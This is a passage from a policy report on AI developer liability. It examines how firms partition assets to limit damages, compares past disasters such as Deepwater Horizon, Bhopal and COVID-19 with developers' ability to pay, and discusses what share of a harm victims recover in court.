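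The taxi owners also borrowed against their medallions, which were worth about $275,000 each. A victim who seized a heavily mortgaged medallion got little, because the lender was paid first. Borrowing reduces what claimants can recover only if the money then leaves the company, for example as dividends, share buybacks or high salaries, because claimants can take any cash the company keeps.

In a "Texas two-step," a company uses a Texas law to split in two and choose which half gets which assets and debts. One half takes the business and the other takes the injury claims. The half with the claims then files for bankruptcy, which halts the lawsuits against it. Unlike the other methods, this is one a firm can try after the harm has happened.

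In 2021, Johnson & Johnson used the two-step to move claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer into a new company, LTL Management, which had a right to about $61.5 billion in funding. In January 2023, a federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy because a company with that much support was not in financial distress. Bankruptcy judges rejected two more attempts, in July 2023 and March 2025. But a Georgia-Pacific company that filed for bankruptcy in 2017 has kept asbestos claimants waiting for years. A fully funded two-step barely changes W and hurts victims mainly through delay and weaker bargaining power. A two-step lowers W only if the parent promises less than it could have paid.

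### When courts look past the structure

A court may pierce the corporate veil and hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's debts if the parent mixed their money, ignored the formalities of running separate companies or used the subsidiary for fraud. Ordinary supervision, such as appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and setting its general policies, does not make the parent liable.

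The corporate form also does not protect a parent company from liability for its own acts. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about the cost of cleaning up a chemical plant, the Supreme Court held that a parent could be directly liable if it had run the polluting facility itself, for example by having its own employee manage the plant's waste.

Courts can also reverse some transfers. If a company pays its owners while insolvent, or if the payment leaves it with too little money to operate, its creditors may be able to recover the money, but usually only if the payment was made within about the last two to four years. A firm that partitions its assets long before an accident is therefore safer than one that waits until it expects claims.

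### How secured debt can improve care

Che and Spier show that pledging assets to a lender can make a firm more careful. In their example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, which keeps its value, and expects to earn another $200 from the cab. There is a 10 percent chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. The normal interest rate is zero.

If the lender collects first, it always gets its $300 back, so it charges no interest. If the victim collects first, the lender gets nothing after an accident, so it requires a repayment of about $333 when there is no accident.

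| | Lender collects first | Victim collects first |
|---|---|---|
| Victim collects after an accident | $200 | $500 |
| Entrepreneur keeps if there is no accident | $200 | $167 |
| Entrepreneur keeps after an accident | Nothing | Nothing |

An accident costs the entrepreneur $200 if the lender collects first and only $167 if the victim does. Secured debt therefore gives the entrepreneur more reason to drive carefully, although it leaves the victim with less.

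This result depends on the size of the loan. The medallion and the earnings are worth $500 together, so a secured lender could safely lend $500. The entrepreneur could then buy the medallion, keep the other $200 at once and have nothing left to lose in an accident. Che and Spier find that owners will borrow too much for this reason. They propose that secured lenders rank ahead of victims up to a set limit and behind them for anything more.

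### Do firms restructure when liability rises?

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 gave tanker owners a reason to split their fleets into separate companies. The Act kept federal limits on liability but, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*, it raised shipowners' liability substantially and left state laws in force, most of which allowed unlimited claims for cleanup. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. Much of this increase could have come before the Act, since the comparison starts ten years earlier.

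News reports from 1990 tie other changes more closely to the law. Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would ship less oil to the United States in their own vessels. A Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and bear the liability risk, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

Yet Brooks (2002), in *Liability and organizational choice*, found that oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill raised their liability. Contractors with little to lose take less care, so if the company that hired them is still liable for their accidents, those accidents can cost it more than it saves by outsourcing. Tankers owned by the major oil companies also appear more likely than others to call at ports where the law makes the cargo owner liable.

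Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards that take many years to cause disease, such as toxic substances in the workplace. The delay gives a large company time to hand the work to someone else before any claims arrive. Their regression analysis covers small firms that entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980. In a later chapter in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations into risky industries. Che and Spier report an estimated 20 percent increase in small corporations.

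But the number of small firms is only indirect evidence of what large ones were doing. Alberini and Austin, in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared pollution releases under different state liability laws. They concluded that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes under strict liability but had not necessarily become more numerous. They also found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, so any partitioning did not cancel the benefits of strict liability.

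### What happens to care

The *Bestfoods* ruling let researchers measure how protecting parent companies from their subsidiaries' liabilities affects care. Before the ruling, some federal appeals courts had made parents pay for an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. The Supreme Court rejected those tests, which gave parents in the affected regions the protection that parents elsewhere already had.

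Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. In the five years after the ruling, newly protected subsidiaries increased their ground pollution by about 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. The increase was about 17 percent for subsidiaries of listed companies. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional cause other than the ruling is less likely.

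The newly protected plants also made 15 to 17 percent fewer process changes aimed at reducing pollution. Their output did not change measurably, so the extra pollution seems to have come from taking less care. The effects were strongest at subsidiaries with poor credit, as one would expect if the prospect of insolvency caused them.

The estimate of extra pollution is fragile. Nearly 85 percent of the plant records show no ground pollution. Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms, which can give misleading results with so many zeros. Other finance researchers reran the simplest version of the analysis on the same data with Poisson regression, which doesn't need this adjustment. They estimated a 5 percent fall in pollution, with a margin of error from roughly a 27 percent fall to a 25 percent rise. That range is too wide to rule out the original finding. The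 drop in pollution-control measures is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the logarithms.

Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each additional layer of companies in a corporate group was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies may add layers because they already have dirty plants.

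Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large oil and gas drillers in Texas responded to a 2001 law that took away some of the protection of bankruptcy. The law required drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often in the two years after the change than in the two years before, while large drillers' violations barely changed. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

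The Texas results show that bankruptcy protection had kept some dangerous firms in business, but not that anyone had made a firm small on purpose. Boomhower also acknowledges that the cost of arranging coverage can drive out firms that should have stayed.

Sales of old wells are closer to deliberate partitioning. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue US wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies. In later years, wells that changed hands produced about as much as other wells, but their owners were less likely to plug them. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Avoiding that cost may not be the only motive for a sale, since a buyer might also run an old well more cheaply.

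### Where AI developers keep their assets

There is no public evidence that a frontier AI developer has divided its business to escape liability. But developers already have corporate structures that would affect how much victims could collect.

Google LLC, the Alphabet subsidiary that provides the Gemini models, also runs Google's search and advertising businesses, so a successful claim against it could reach the profits from those businesses. Google DeepMind also has a British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, which earns its revenue by selling research services to the rest of the group. If a court held only the British company liable, victims would have far fewer assets to collect from.

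OpenAI's structure is more complicated. *The New York Times* named eight OpenAI entities as defendants in its December 2023 copyright suit. The complexity came largely from OpenAI's attempt to raise money from investors while a nonprofit kept control, but victims would still have to work out which entity was liable and what it owned.

In 2025, Meta arranged for funds managed by Blue Owl Capital to own 80 percent of a $27 billion Louisiana data center project, which Meta leases. The purpose was to finance construction, but the arrangement also means that people with claims against Meta cannot seize most of the data center.

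A developer might put its riskiest deployments in a separate company, though this is conjecture. For example, a subsidiary with $5 billion could license a powerful model from its parent and sell it for automated biology research. The subsidiary would be liable for its own mistakes, such as failing to check who its customers were. But victims could sue the parent directly for training or testing the model carelessly. They might also succeed against the parent if its employees ran the service day to day, as in *Bestfoods*. The arrangement would protect the parent best when the parent had taken due care with the model and the subsidiary had used it negligently.

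To escape claims over training, a developer would have to keep its wealth out of the company that trains its models. An affiliate could hold the cash and pay the computing bills as they arrived. But suppliers with contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars would probably demand a guarantee from the affiliate, and large customers might too. Such guarantees would protect suppliers and customers, but not strangers harmed by the model.

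Large groups have more to gain than standalone developers from putting AI work in a separate company, because they own valuable businesses unrelated to AI. Alphabet could lose search profits over an accident caused by Gemini, whereas most of Anthropic's value comes from its models. A standalone developer could shield some of its cash, but it would find it harder to separate its valuable models from the dangerous work of developing and running them.

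Large companies can also profit from AI as shareholders. Amazon and Google own minority stakes in Anthropic, and if an accident bankrupted Anthropic, limited liability would generally protect their other assets. Both companies have obvious commercial reasons to invest, so the stakes are not evidence that they are trying to avoid liability.

### Would a cap discourage partitioning?

Suppose a firm with $100 billion could cause a $500 billion catastrophe. With no cap, it moves the dangerous activity into a subsidiary and leaves only $5 billion exposed. With a $20 billion cap, the subsidiary would save the firm at most $15 billion after a catastrophe instead of $95 billion, which is not enough to justify the move. The victims then collect $20 billion instead of $5 billion. Comparing the cap with the firm's original $100 billion would wrongly suggest that the cap had cost the victims $80 billion.

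The cap may also lead the firm to take more care. On the probability curve from the earlier $500 billion example, it would not, because the firm spends nothing with either $5 billion or $20 billion at stake. But suppose safety is ten times cheaper, so that every $50 million cuts the remaining probability by about 63 percent, starting from 2 percent. With L billion dollars at stake, the firm's care and expected damages together cost it, in billions of dollars,

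0.05 · ln(0.4L) + 0.05

and the probability of a catastrophe is 0.05/L. Cutting the amount at stake from $100 billion to $5 billion saves the firm 0.05 · ln(20), or about $150 million. With the cap, the amount at stake falls only from $20 billion to $5 billion, which saves 0.05 · ln(4), or about $69 million. The firm sets up the subsidiary if doing so costs less than it saves.

| Cost of partitioning | At stake without a cap | At stake with a $20 billion cap | Probability without a cap | Probability with the cap |
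|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $69 million | $5 billion | $5 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $69 million to $150 million | $5 billion | $20 billion | 1% | 0.25% |
| Above $150 million | $100 billion | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.25% |

The argument for the cap holds only in the middle row, where partitioning is neither very cheap nor expensive. If partitioning is very cheap, the firm partitions its assets even with the cap, so the cap has no effect. If it is expensive, the firm would have left all $100 billion exposed without the cap, and the cap makes a catastrophe five times as likely.

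A lawmaker may not know which row applies. On these numbers, the cap lowers the probability by 0.75 percentage points in the middle row and raises it by 0.2 points in the last, so it reduces risk on average if the middle row is at least 27 percent as likely as the last. This threshold is low because the firm would leave little exposed. If the subsidiary had $15 billion instead of $5 billion, the middle row would have to be at least 2.4 times as likely as the last.

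The argument also assumes that courts would respect the subsidiary, which is doubtful when the parent trained the model. To discourage partitioning, the cap would have to cover the claims the firm fears most. The federal limits in the Oil Pollution Act did not protect tanker owners where state law allowed unlimited claims, and an American cap would not stop foreign courts from awarding more. The firm would also have to expect the cap to last, or it might partition anyway in case Congress repeals it. A cap that rose with the size of the liable company could encourage partitioning, because a small subsidiary would get a lower cap.

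Even if all of this held, a law could discourage partitioning without reducing what the firm has at stake. It could make the parent liable for the subsidiary's accidents, as Pommey recommends on the basis of a model, or require the subsidiary to hold enough assets or insurance. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the revenue of a developer's affiliates already counts toward the threshold for stricter rules. A liability law could count their assets in the same way.

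AI developers generally face uncapped liability today, and none is known to have moved its main models into a thinly funded company. This suggests that partitioning currently costs them more than it saves, which is the case in the last row of the table, where a cap does harm. That could change after the first very large judgment against a developer.

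## Past disasters compared with developers' balance sheets

No known AI accident has cost anywhere near $20 billion, so the costs of other disasters are the best guide to how large AI harms could be. Amounts in the tables are in 2025 dollars, adjusted for US inflation, with yen converted at 150 to the dollar.

### What eight disasters cost

In July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in lost revenue and extra expenses. The average loss per company ranged by industry from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. The total leaves out smaller companies and most foreign ones, so the worldwide loss was higher. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about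 $500 million.

Insurance payouts would have understated this harm. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion, and Gorelick (2024) reports that two other firms also expected most of the damage to go uninsured. The credits CrowdStrike offered its customers, worth about $60 million according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, were about 1 percent of Parametrix's figure.

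In 2017, Russian military hackers planted the NotPetya malware in Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies worldwide, and a White House assessment put the damage at $10 billion. Nobody has published a breakdown of that figure. Six of the worst-hit companies, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, disclosed losses totaling only about $2.3 billion. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre produced a more detailed estimate for the 2025 attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. It put the cost at £1.9 billion, spread over some 5,000 organizations.

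There is no agreed total for the losses from the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. India sued for $3.3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million. The Indian government has counted 5,295 deaths, and other estimates exceed 15,000. US transportation officials now use a value of roughly $13 million per death when they weigh safety rules. At $13 million each, the 5,295 deaths alone would come to nearly $70 billion.

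Estimates of the cost of the September 11 attacks differ mainly in what they include. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York counted property damage, cleanup and lost earnings, and arrived at $33 billion to $36 billion. New York City's comptroller added several years of lost economic output and arrived at $83 billion to $95 billion. Neither estimate includes the cost of the wars that followed.

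The Japanese government estimates the cost of the Fukushima nuclear accident at ¥23.4 trillion, which covers compensation, decontamination and dismantling the reactors. In 2019, the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, estimated ¥35 trillion to ¥81 trillion, depending largely on how Japan dealt with the contaminated water and the reactors.

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers published the $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19 in the United States in October 2020. Slightly less than half is lost output. The rest is the value assigned to deaths and lasting illness, at $7 million per death. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for the whole world was lower, at $13.8 trillion, because it counted only lost output.

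| Disaster | Total loss | Paid by those responsible | Basis of the loss estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack, 2025 | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Model of losses at the company, its suppliers and its dealers |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.5 billion | About $60 million in credits | Parametrix's model of direct losses at large US companies |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | $9 billion | $1.2 billion | India's legal claim |
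| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | $13 billion | Nothing | White House assessment |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | $90 billion | $90 billion | BP's recorded costs, including cleanup and fines |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | $60–170 billion | Nothing from the attackers; roughly $2–3 billion from airlines, security companies and their insurers | Property and earnings; the high figure adds lost output |
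| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | $160–540 billion | More than $65 billion, mostly with money the state supplied | Government budget; the high figure is a private estimate |
| COVID-19 in the United States | $20 trillion | Nothing | Lost output, deaths and illness |

The Deepwater Horizon figure is the least comparable with the others because it is what the spill cost BP. It includes fines, which don't measure harm, and leaves out harm that nobody paid for. One survey-based study estimated that American households would together have paid about $17 billion to prevent the damage to nature from another such spill.

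### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. The spill released more than 200 million gallons and was the largest ever in US waters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*.

BP was strictly liable under the Oil Pollution Act, which capped damages at $75 million but did not cap cleanup costs. BP had net assets of about $100 billion at the end of 2009, more than a thousand times the cap.

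BP never relied on the cap. Under pressure from the Obama administration, it set up a $20 billion compensation fund, as Claims Journal (2010) reports. That October, BP (2010) told a federal court that it had chosen to waive the cap and had already paid claims "many times over" the capped amount. Three other companies that shared responsibility for the spill had not waived the cap. One of them, the rig's operator Transocean, had asked a court to limit its liability to about $27 million under an 1851 shipping law.

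BP might have lost the cap's protection anyway. The cap did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken safety regulations (PBS, 2010). BP denied being grossly negligent, but a federal judge ruled in 2014 that it had been. BP also wanted to keep drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, which required the government's permission. Giving up the cap therefore probably cost BP much less than the size of the claims suggests.

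BP's recorded cost for the Deepwater Horizon spill rose from $40.9 billion in 2010 to $65.8 billion by the end of 2017 (BP 2018). Adjusting each year's costs for inflation gives a total of roughly $90 billion in 2025 dollars. In 2015, BP reached a settlement worth more than $20 billion with the federal government and five states, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* (2015). The settlement included a $5.5 billion civil penalty, which Fortune (2015) reports BP could pay in stages until 2030. A separate program for private claimants received nearly 400,000 claims. Bousso reports in *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion* that those resolved in late 2017 came to about seven times what BP had expected.

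The cap would not have reduced that total to $75 million, because much of it was for cleanup and fines. BP spent $17.7 billion in cash on the spill in 2010 alone. Only $5 billion of that went into the compensation fund, and most of the rest paid for stopping the leak and cleaning up.

### How BP stayed solvent

BP had about $8 billion in cash at the start of 2010, and it was not clear that the company would survive the spill. In June, the Los Angeles Times (2010) quoted one observer who called its future "very questionable." BP's shares fell from 655 pence on the day of the explosion to 296 pence two months later. With about 18.8 billion shares, that was a loss of roughly $100 billion in market value, well above what the spill eventually cost the company.

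BP raised money by canceling three quarterly dividends, cutting investment, borrowing, and selling oil fields and other assets. By December, it had sold more than $21 billion of assets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Once mired, BP on firmer ground* (2010). The newspaper also reported that BP had started with little debt and expected its operations to generate $26 billion in cash the next year. None of the money came from outside insurers. BP generally bought insurance only when a law or contract required it, and it bore its entire share of the spill's costs, according to its *Annual Financial Report* (2011).

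BP also had time to pay. It could spread its payments to the compensation fund over three and a half years, and it pledged income from its Gulf oil and gas production as security. In the second quarter of 2020, ten years after the explosion, BP (2020) still reported $1.1 billion in spill payments.

BP's business recovered quickly. Fuel sales at some BP stations near the Gulf fell by as much as 30 percent in the spring of 2010 but picked up in the second half of the year. BP lost $3.3 billion in 2010 after earning $16.8 billion in 2009. In 2011, it earned $23.9 billion by its preferred measure, which leaves out changes in the value of its oil inventories.

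### What the BP case can show about caps

The BP case is strong evidence that a firm can pay far more than the cash it holds. BP eventually bore costs about eight times the cash it held before the spill. It could do so because it had valuable assets to sell, its business kept earning, and it could spread the payments over many years. An AI developer could do the same only if its customers stayed. That is less certain than it was for BP, because crude oil sells at the world price whoever produces it.

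The BP case also shows that a statutory cap may not determine what a company ends up paying. Political pressure can push a rich and unpopular company to pay more, but it can also reduce what a company owes. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed a limit on liability for the airlines whose planes were hijacked, so that they would owe no more than their insurance covered. The airlines had no such limit when they decided how much to spend on security. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety would have to read the law and also guess what a future government might do.

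But the case cannot show whether the $75 million cap made BP less careful. Nobody can observe how BP would have drilled the well without a cap, and BP already had a strong reason to avoid a spill because its liability for cleanup costs was unlimited. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster blamed management failures across the industry. It also recommended raising the cap, but that was a policy judgment, not a finding that the cap had caused the explosion.

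BP's survival is weak evidence that a company with less to sell would survive too. Japanese law did not cap the liability of Tepco, the operator of the Fukushima plant, but the company could not pay. A state-backed fund advanced most of the compensation, and in 2012 the government took control of Tepco in return for ¥1 trillion in new capital.

### Which losses a $20 billion cap would change

The next table shows what two AI developers would pay if they owed damages for the full loss from each disaster. The large developer can pay $200 billion, roughly Anthropic's cash in late 2026. The small one can pay $6 billion, about what investors thought Mistral was worth in mid-2025. Victims usually recover less than they lose, so the payments in the table are upper limits.

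| Loss the size of | Large developer, no cap | Large developer, $20 billion cap | Small developer, with or without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover ($2.5 billion) | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| CrowdStrike ($5.5 billion) | $5.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Bhopal ($9 billion) | $9 billion | $9 billion | $6 billion |
| NotPetya ($13 billion) | $13 billion | $13 billion | $6 billion |
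| Deepwater Horizon ($90 billion) | $90 billion | $20 billion | $6 billion |
| September 11 ($60–170 billion) | $60–170 billion | $20 billion | $6 billion |
| Fukushima ($160–540 billion) | $160–200 billion | $20 billion | $6 billion |
| COVID-19 ($20 trillion) | $200 billion | $20 billion | $6 billion |

For the large developer, the cap changes nothing in the first four rows. It matters most to victims of a disaster like Deepwater Horizon or September 11, because the developer could pay for all of the harm but the cap would leave $40 billion to $150 billion of it unpaid. After a pandemic like COVID-19, the cap would save the developer $180 billion, but victims would recover hardly any of their losses either way.

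For some disasters, the comparison depends on which estimate of the cost is used. The large developer could pay for Fukushima on the government's estimate, but the highest private estimate is far beyond its means. A company as rich as Alphabet might be able to pay even that. Bhopal's cost is well below the cap if measured by India's legal claim, but several times above it if each death is valued at the figure American regulators use. Of these eight disasters, only COVID-19 is clearly beyond any developer's means.

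The cap never affects the small developer, because an attack like NotPetya would already bankrupt it. Even the CrowdStrike row overstates what the developer could pay, since a company that investors value at $6 billion could hardly raise $5.5 billion just after causing a disaster.

### Matching AI harms to the scale

Official definitions of an AI catastrophe start at the small end of this scale. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident that did $19 billion in damage would far exceed that threshold and still fall below a $20 billion cap.

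Damage from a malfunction in widely used AI software would probably fall below the cap too. The CrowdStrike outage is a good analogy, because one supplier's mistake reached thousands of organizations before anyone could stop it. But CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, and the update mainly made computers stop working. A faulty AI agent might keep running and delete records or send payments for days before anyone noticed.

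The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by an expert panel with the backing of more than 30 governments, reports that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. The Jaguar Land Rover attack is a fair guide to the cost of an attack on one large company, and NotPetya to the cost of malware that spreads out of control. Malware that used AI to find new ways into systems as defenders closed the old ones could do more damage than NotPetya did.

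The comparison is a weaker guide to who would pay. NotPetya's creators worked for a government, and an AI developer whose model had helped them would be only one contributor to the harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate. They argue that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse of their systems, but courts have not settled whether the companies are.

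The cost of an attack on a power grid would depend mostly on how long the power stayed off. In April 2025, an accidental blackout cut off nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal for much of a day. Spain's main employers' association estimated the cost at €1.6 billion, or about $1.8 billion. In a 2015 scenario from Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, malware damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States and leaves some areas without power for weeks. The estimated cost to the US economy ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, or roughly $330 billion to $1.4 trillion in 2025 dollars. These figures depend on assumptions about an attack that has never happened. The cost of a grid attack could therefore be well below a $20 billion cap or far above what the large developer could pay.

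An attack using a chemical weapon made with AI's help could kill about as many people as the Bhopal disaster and do about as much economic damage as the September 11 attacks. Both comparisons are rough. Bhopal was an accident at a plant that already stored tons of poisonous gas, which attackers would have to make or steal. Much of the cost of September 11 came from the destruction of some of the most expensive buildings in the world.

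Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to an AI system escaping human control, because in both cases the damage could exceed what the industry could pay. They acknowledge that the causes and likelihood of an AI catastrophe seem less clear than those of a meltdown. Fukushima is also a weak guide to the amount of damage, because most of the serious contamination stayed within one region of Japan, whereas copies of an AI model could spread to computers anywhere.

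Help with a biological weapon is the AI harm most likely to cost more than any developer could pay. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity and biology experts about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. At the $7 million per death that Cutler and Summers used, 100,000 deaths would cost $700 billion, not counting illness or lost output.

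An epidemic caused by a biological attack would do its damage much as COVID-19 did, because people would fall ill, stay home and stop spending whatever the origin of the virus. The typical biological attack is much smaller. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and decontaminating the buildings cost a few hundred million dollars. Damage from a similar attack carried out with AI help would fall far below a $20 billion cap.

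Human extinction can't be compared with a developer's balance sheet, since nobody would be left to claim damages. Trout argues that measures against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that they share causes. If so, a cap that weakens a developer's reasons to prevent a $90 billion accident could also make extinction more likely.

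## How much of a harm becomes payable liability

We compared past disasters with developers' balance sheets as if a developer would owe damages for the whole loss. Victims usually recover less, because some cannot prove their claims, others never sue, and the law leaves certain losses uncompensated. Payable liability is the part of a harm that courts or settlements would require the developer to pay, before any cap or insolvency reduces the payment. The recovery ratio, r, is payable liability divided by the harm.

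The developer pays min(rh, W) without a cap and min(rh, W, K) with one. If r is 0.25, a $20 billion cap has no effect until the harm passes $80 billion, because victims of a smaller harm have less than $20 billion to claim. Without a cap, a developer that can pay at most $100 billion reaches that limit only when the harm is $400 billion.

| Harm | Reduction from the cap if r = 1 | Reduction from the cap if r = 0.25 |
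|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $20 billion | None |
| $80 billion | $60 billion | None |
| $200 billion | $80 billion | $30 billion |
| $400 billion or more | $80 billion | $80 billion |

A low ratio of liability to harm makes the cap matter less often, but it doesn't help victims. If an $80 billion harm creates only $20 billion of liability, the developer pays the same amount as it would under full liability with a $20 billion cap. Its incentive to prevent the accident is also reduced by the same amount.

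### Why victims recover less than they lose

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not just that its model did. Ramakrishnan explains that if a model gives dangerous advice and its developer had skipped some safety tests, the victim must show that the tests would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims, because nobody can trace the failure through the model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax rules of proof that would shut out a class of deserving victims. In cases about missing safety warnings, for example, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

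Victims of a cyberattack may not be able to show which model the attackers used. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep logs, but one that lets people download the model has no record of what they do with it. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards developers for releasing models for download, which is riskier.

Developers that appear careful may escape liability. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, imagines that OpenAI runs all the standard tests before releasing a model, and someone then gets around its safeguards to run a huge internet scam. Weil expects OpenAI to avoid liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be less forgiving. Even a strong claim loses value if the victim must spend years getting evidence from the company.

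Courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as breaking the link between another party's carelessness and the harm, though less readily when the crime was foreseeable. A developer that tests its models for misuse would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable. But Congress can still limit liability, as it did in 2005 when it protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

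Negligence law also gives little protection against purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, and nobody is liable under existing negligence doctrine. Ramakrishnan wants courts to change this when an AI's conduct would be a serious wrong if a person did it. The limit matters a great deal for large disasters. Lost output made up nearly half of COVID-19's estimated US cost, so if victims of a similar pandemic could recover nothing for it, r would be little more than 0.5 even before other obstacles lowered it.

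Damages for death are lower than the figures regulators use to value a life. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said this is largely because tort law does not count what a life was worth to the person who lost it. The fund that Congress created for families of September 11 victims gives an idea of the gap. It paid an average of about $2.1 million per death, after subtracting life insurance and other benefits. That is about $3.5 million in 2025 dollars, roughly a quarter of the $13 million that US transportation officials use.

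Many victims never sue because of the cost and delay, or because an illness appears only after the legal deadline. Defendants can offer less to victims who are afraid of losing in court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan report that people with serious injuries tend to recover a smaller share of their losses than people with minor ones, partly because they settle before they know the full cost. If the same pattern holds for AI, r will fall as the harm grows.

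Foreign victims face extra obstacles. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company whose medical chatbot, built on an American model, spreads false health information. The local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

For some harms, r is zero. Nobody could sue over human extinction, or after a catastrophe that stopped the courts from working. Weil groups these with harms that would bankrupt the developer and calls them all "practically non-compensable." This calculation accounts for bankruptcy only in the payment ceiling, W, because including it in r as well would subtract the same money twice.

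### What victims of mass harms recovered

India settled its $3.3 billion claim over the Bhopal gas leak for $470 million, or about 14 percent. Officials accepted claims from roughly 570,000 people, so the settlement averaged about $820 each. Union Carbide stayed in business, so insolvency does not explain the gap. An American judge had sent the case to India in 1986, so the victims lost the chance to win American-sized damages. India later tried to reopen the settlement to get more than $1 billion extra, but its Supreme Court refused in 2023.

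The settlement paid 14 percent of what India claimed, but the claim itself may have been far below the actual harm. If the deaths are valued as they would be in the United States, the settlement covered less than 2 percent of the harm.

After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victims' losses. An appeals court cut the award to $2.5 billion. In 2008, the Supreme Court cut it to $507.5 million, holding that punitive damages in a maritime case like this should not exceed the compensation for actual losses. Exxon earned about $40 billion in 2007 and could easily have paid the original award. The case is better evidence of how courts treat punitive damages than of the share of a harm that victims recover.

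Many bankrupt asbestos companies left trusts that pay each victim a fixed percentage of what the trust considers the claim to be worth. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office reported that these percentages ranged from 1.1 to 100, with a median of 25. That median reflects how little money the companies had left, so it would be a mistake to use it as r. The same is true of the 71.25 percent that PG&E's fire victims received.

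Contracts can also limit recovery. CrowdStrike's credits to its customers came to about 1 percent of the estimated losses, and the company's standard terms restrict what customers can claim. Third parties harmed by an AI model have not agreed to such terms.

None of these cases gives a reliable ratio for AI, so it makes sense to try several. A $20 billion cap first matters at a harm of $40 billion if r is 0.5, about $140 billion if r is 0.14, as at Bhopal, and $200 billion if r is 0.1.

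### Victims who don't sue and firms that can't pay

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan use the term "disappearing defendant" for an injurer who escapes liability because victims cannot identify it, cannot prove their case or find suing too costly. Earlier writers assumed that the chance of escaping liability in this way affects an injurer's care as insolvency does. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that, under strict liability, this is true only when care lowers the probability of an accident but not its severity, and does not use up the assets available for damages.

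The earlier example of a $500 billion catastrophe is such a case. A firm that could pay the whole amount, but has only a one-in-four chance of being held liable, expects to pay as much after a catastrophe as a firm that is sure to be liable but has only $125 billion. Both firms spend $0.8 billion on care.

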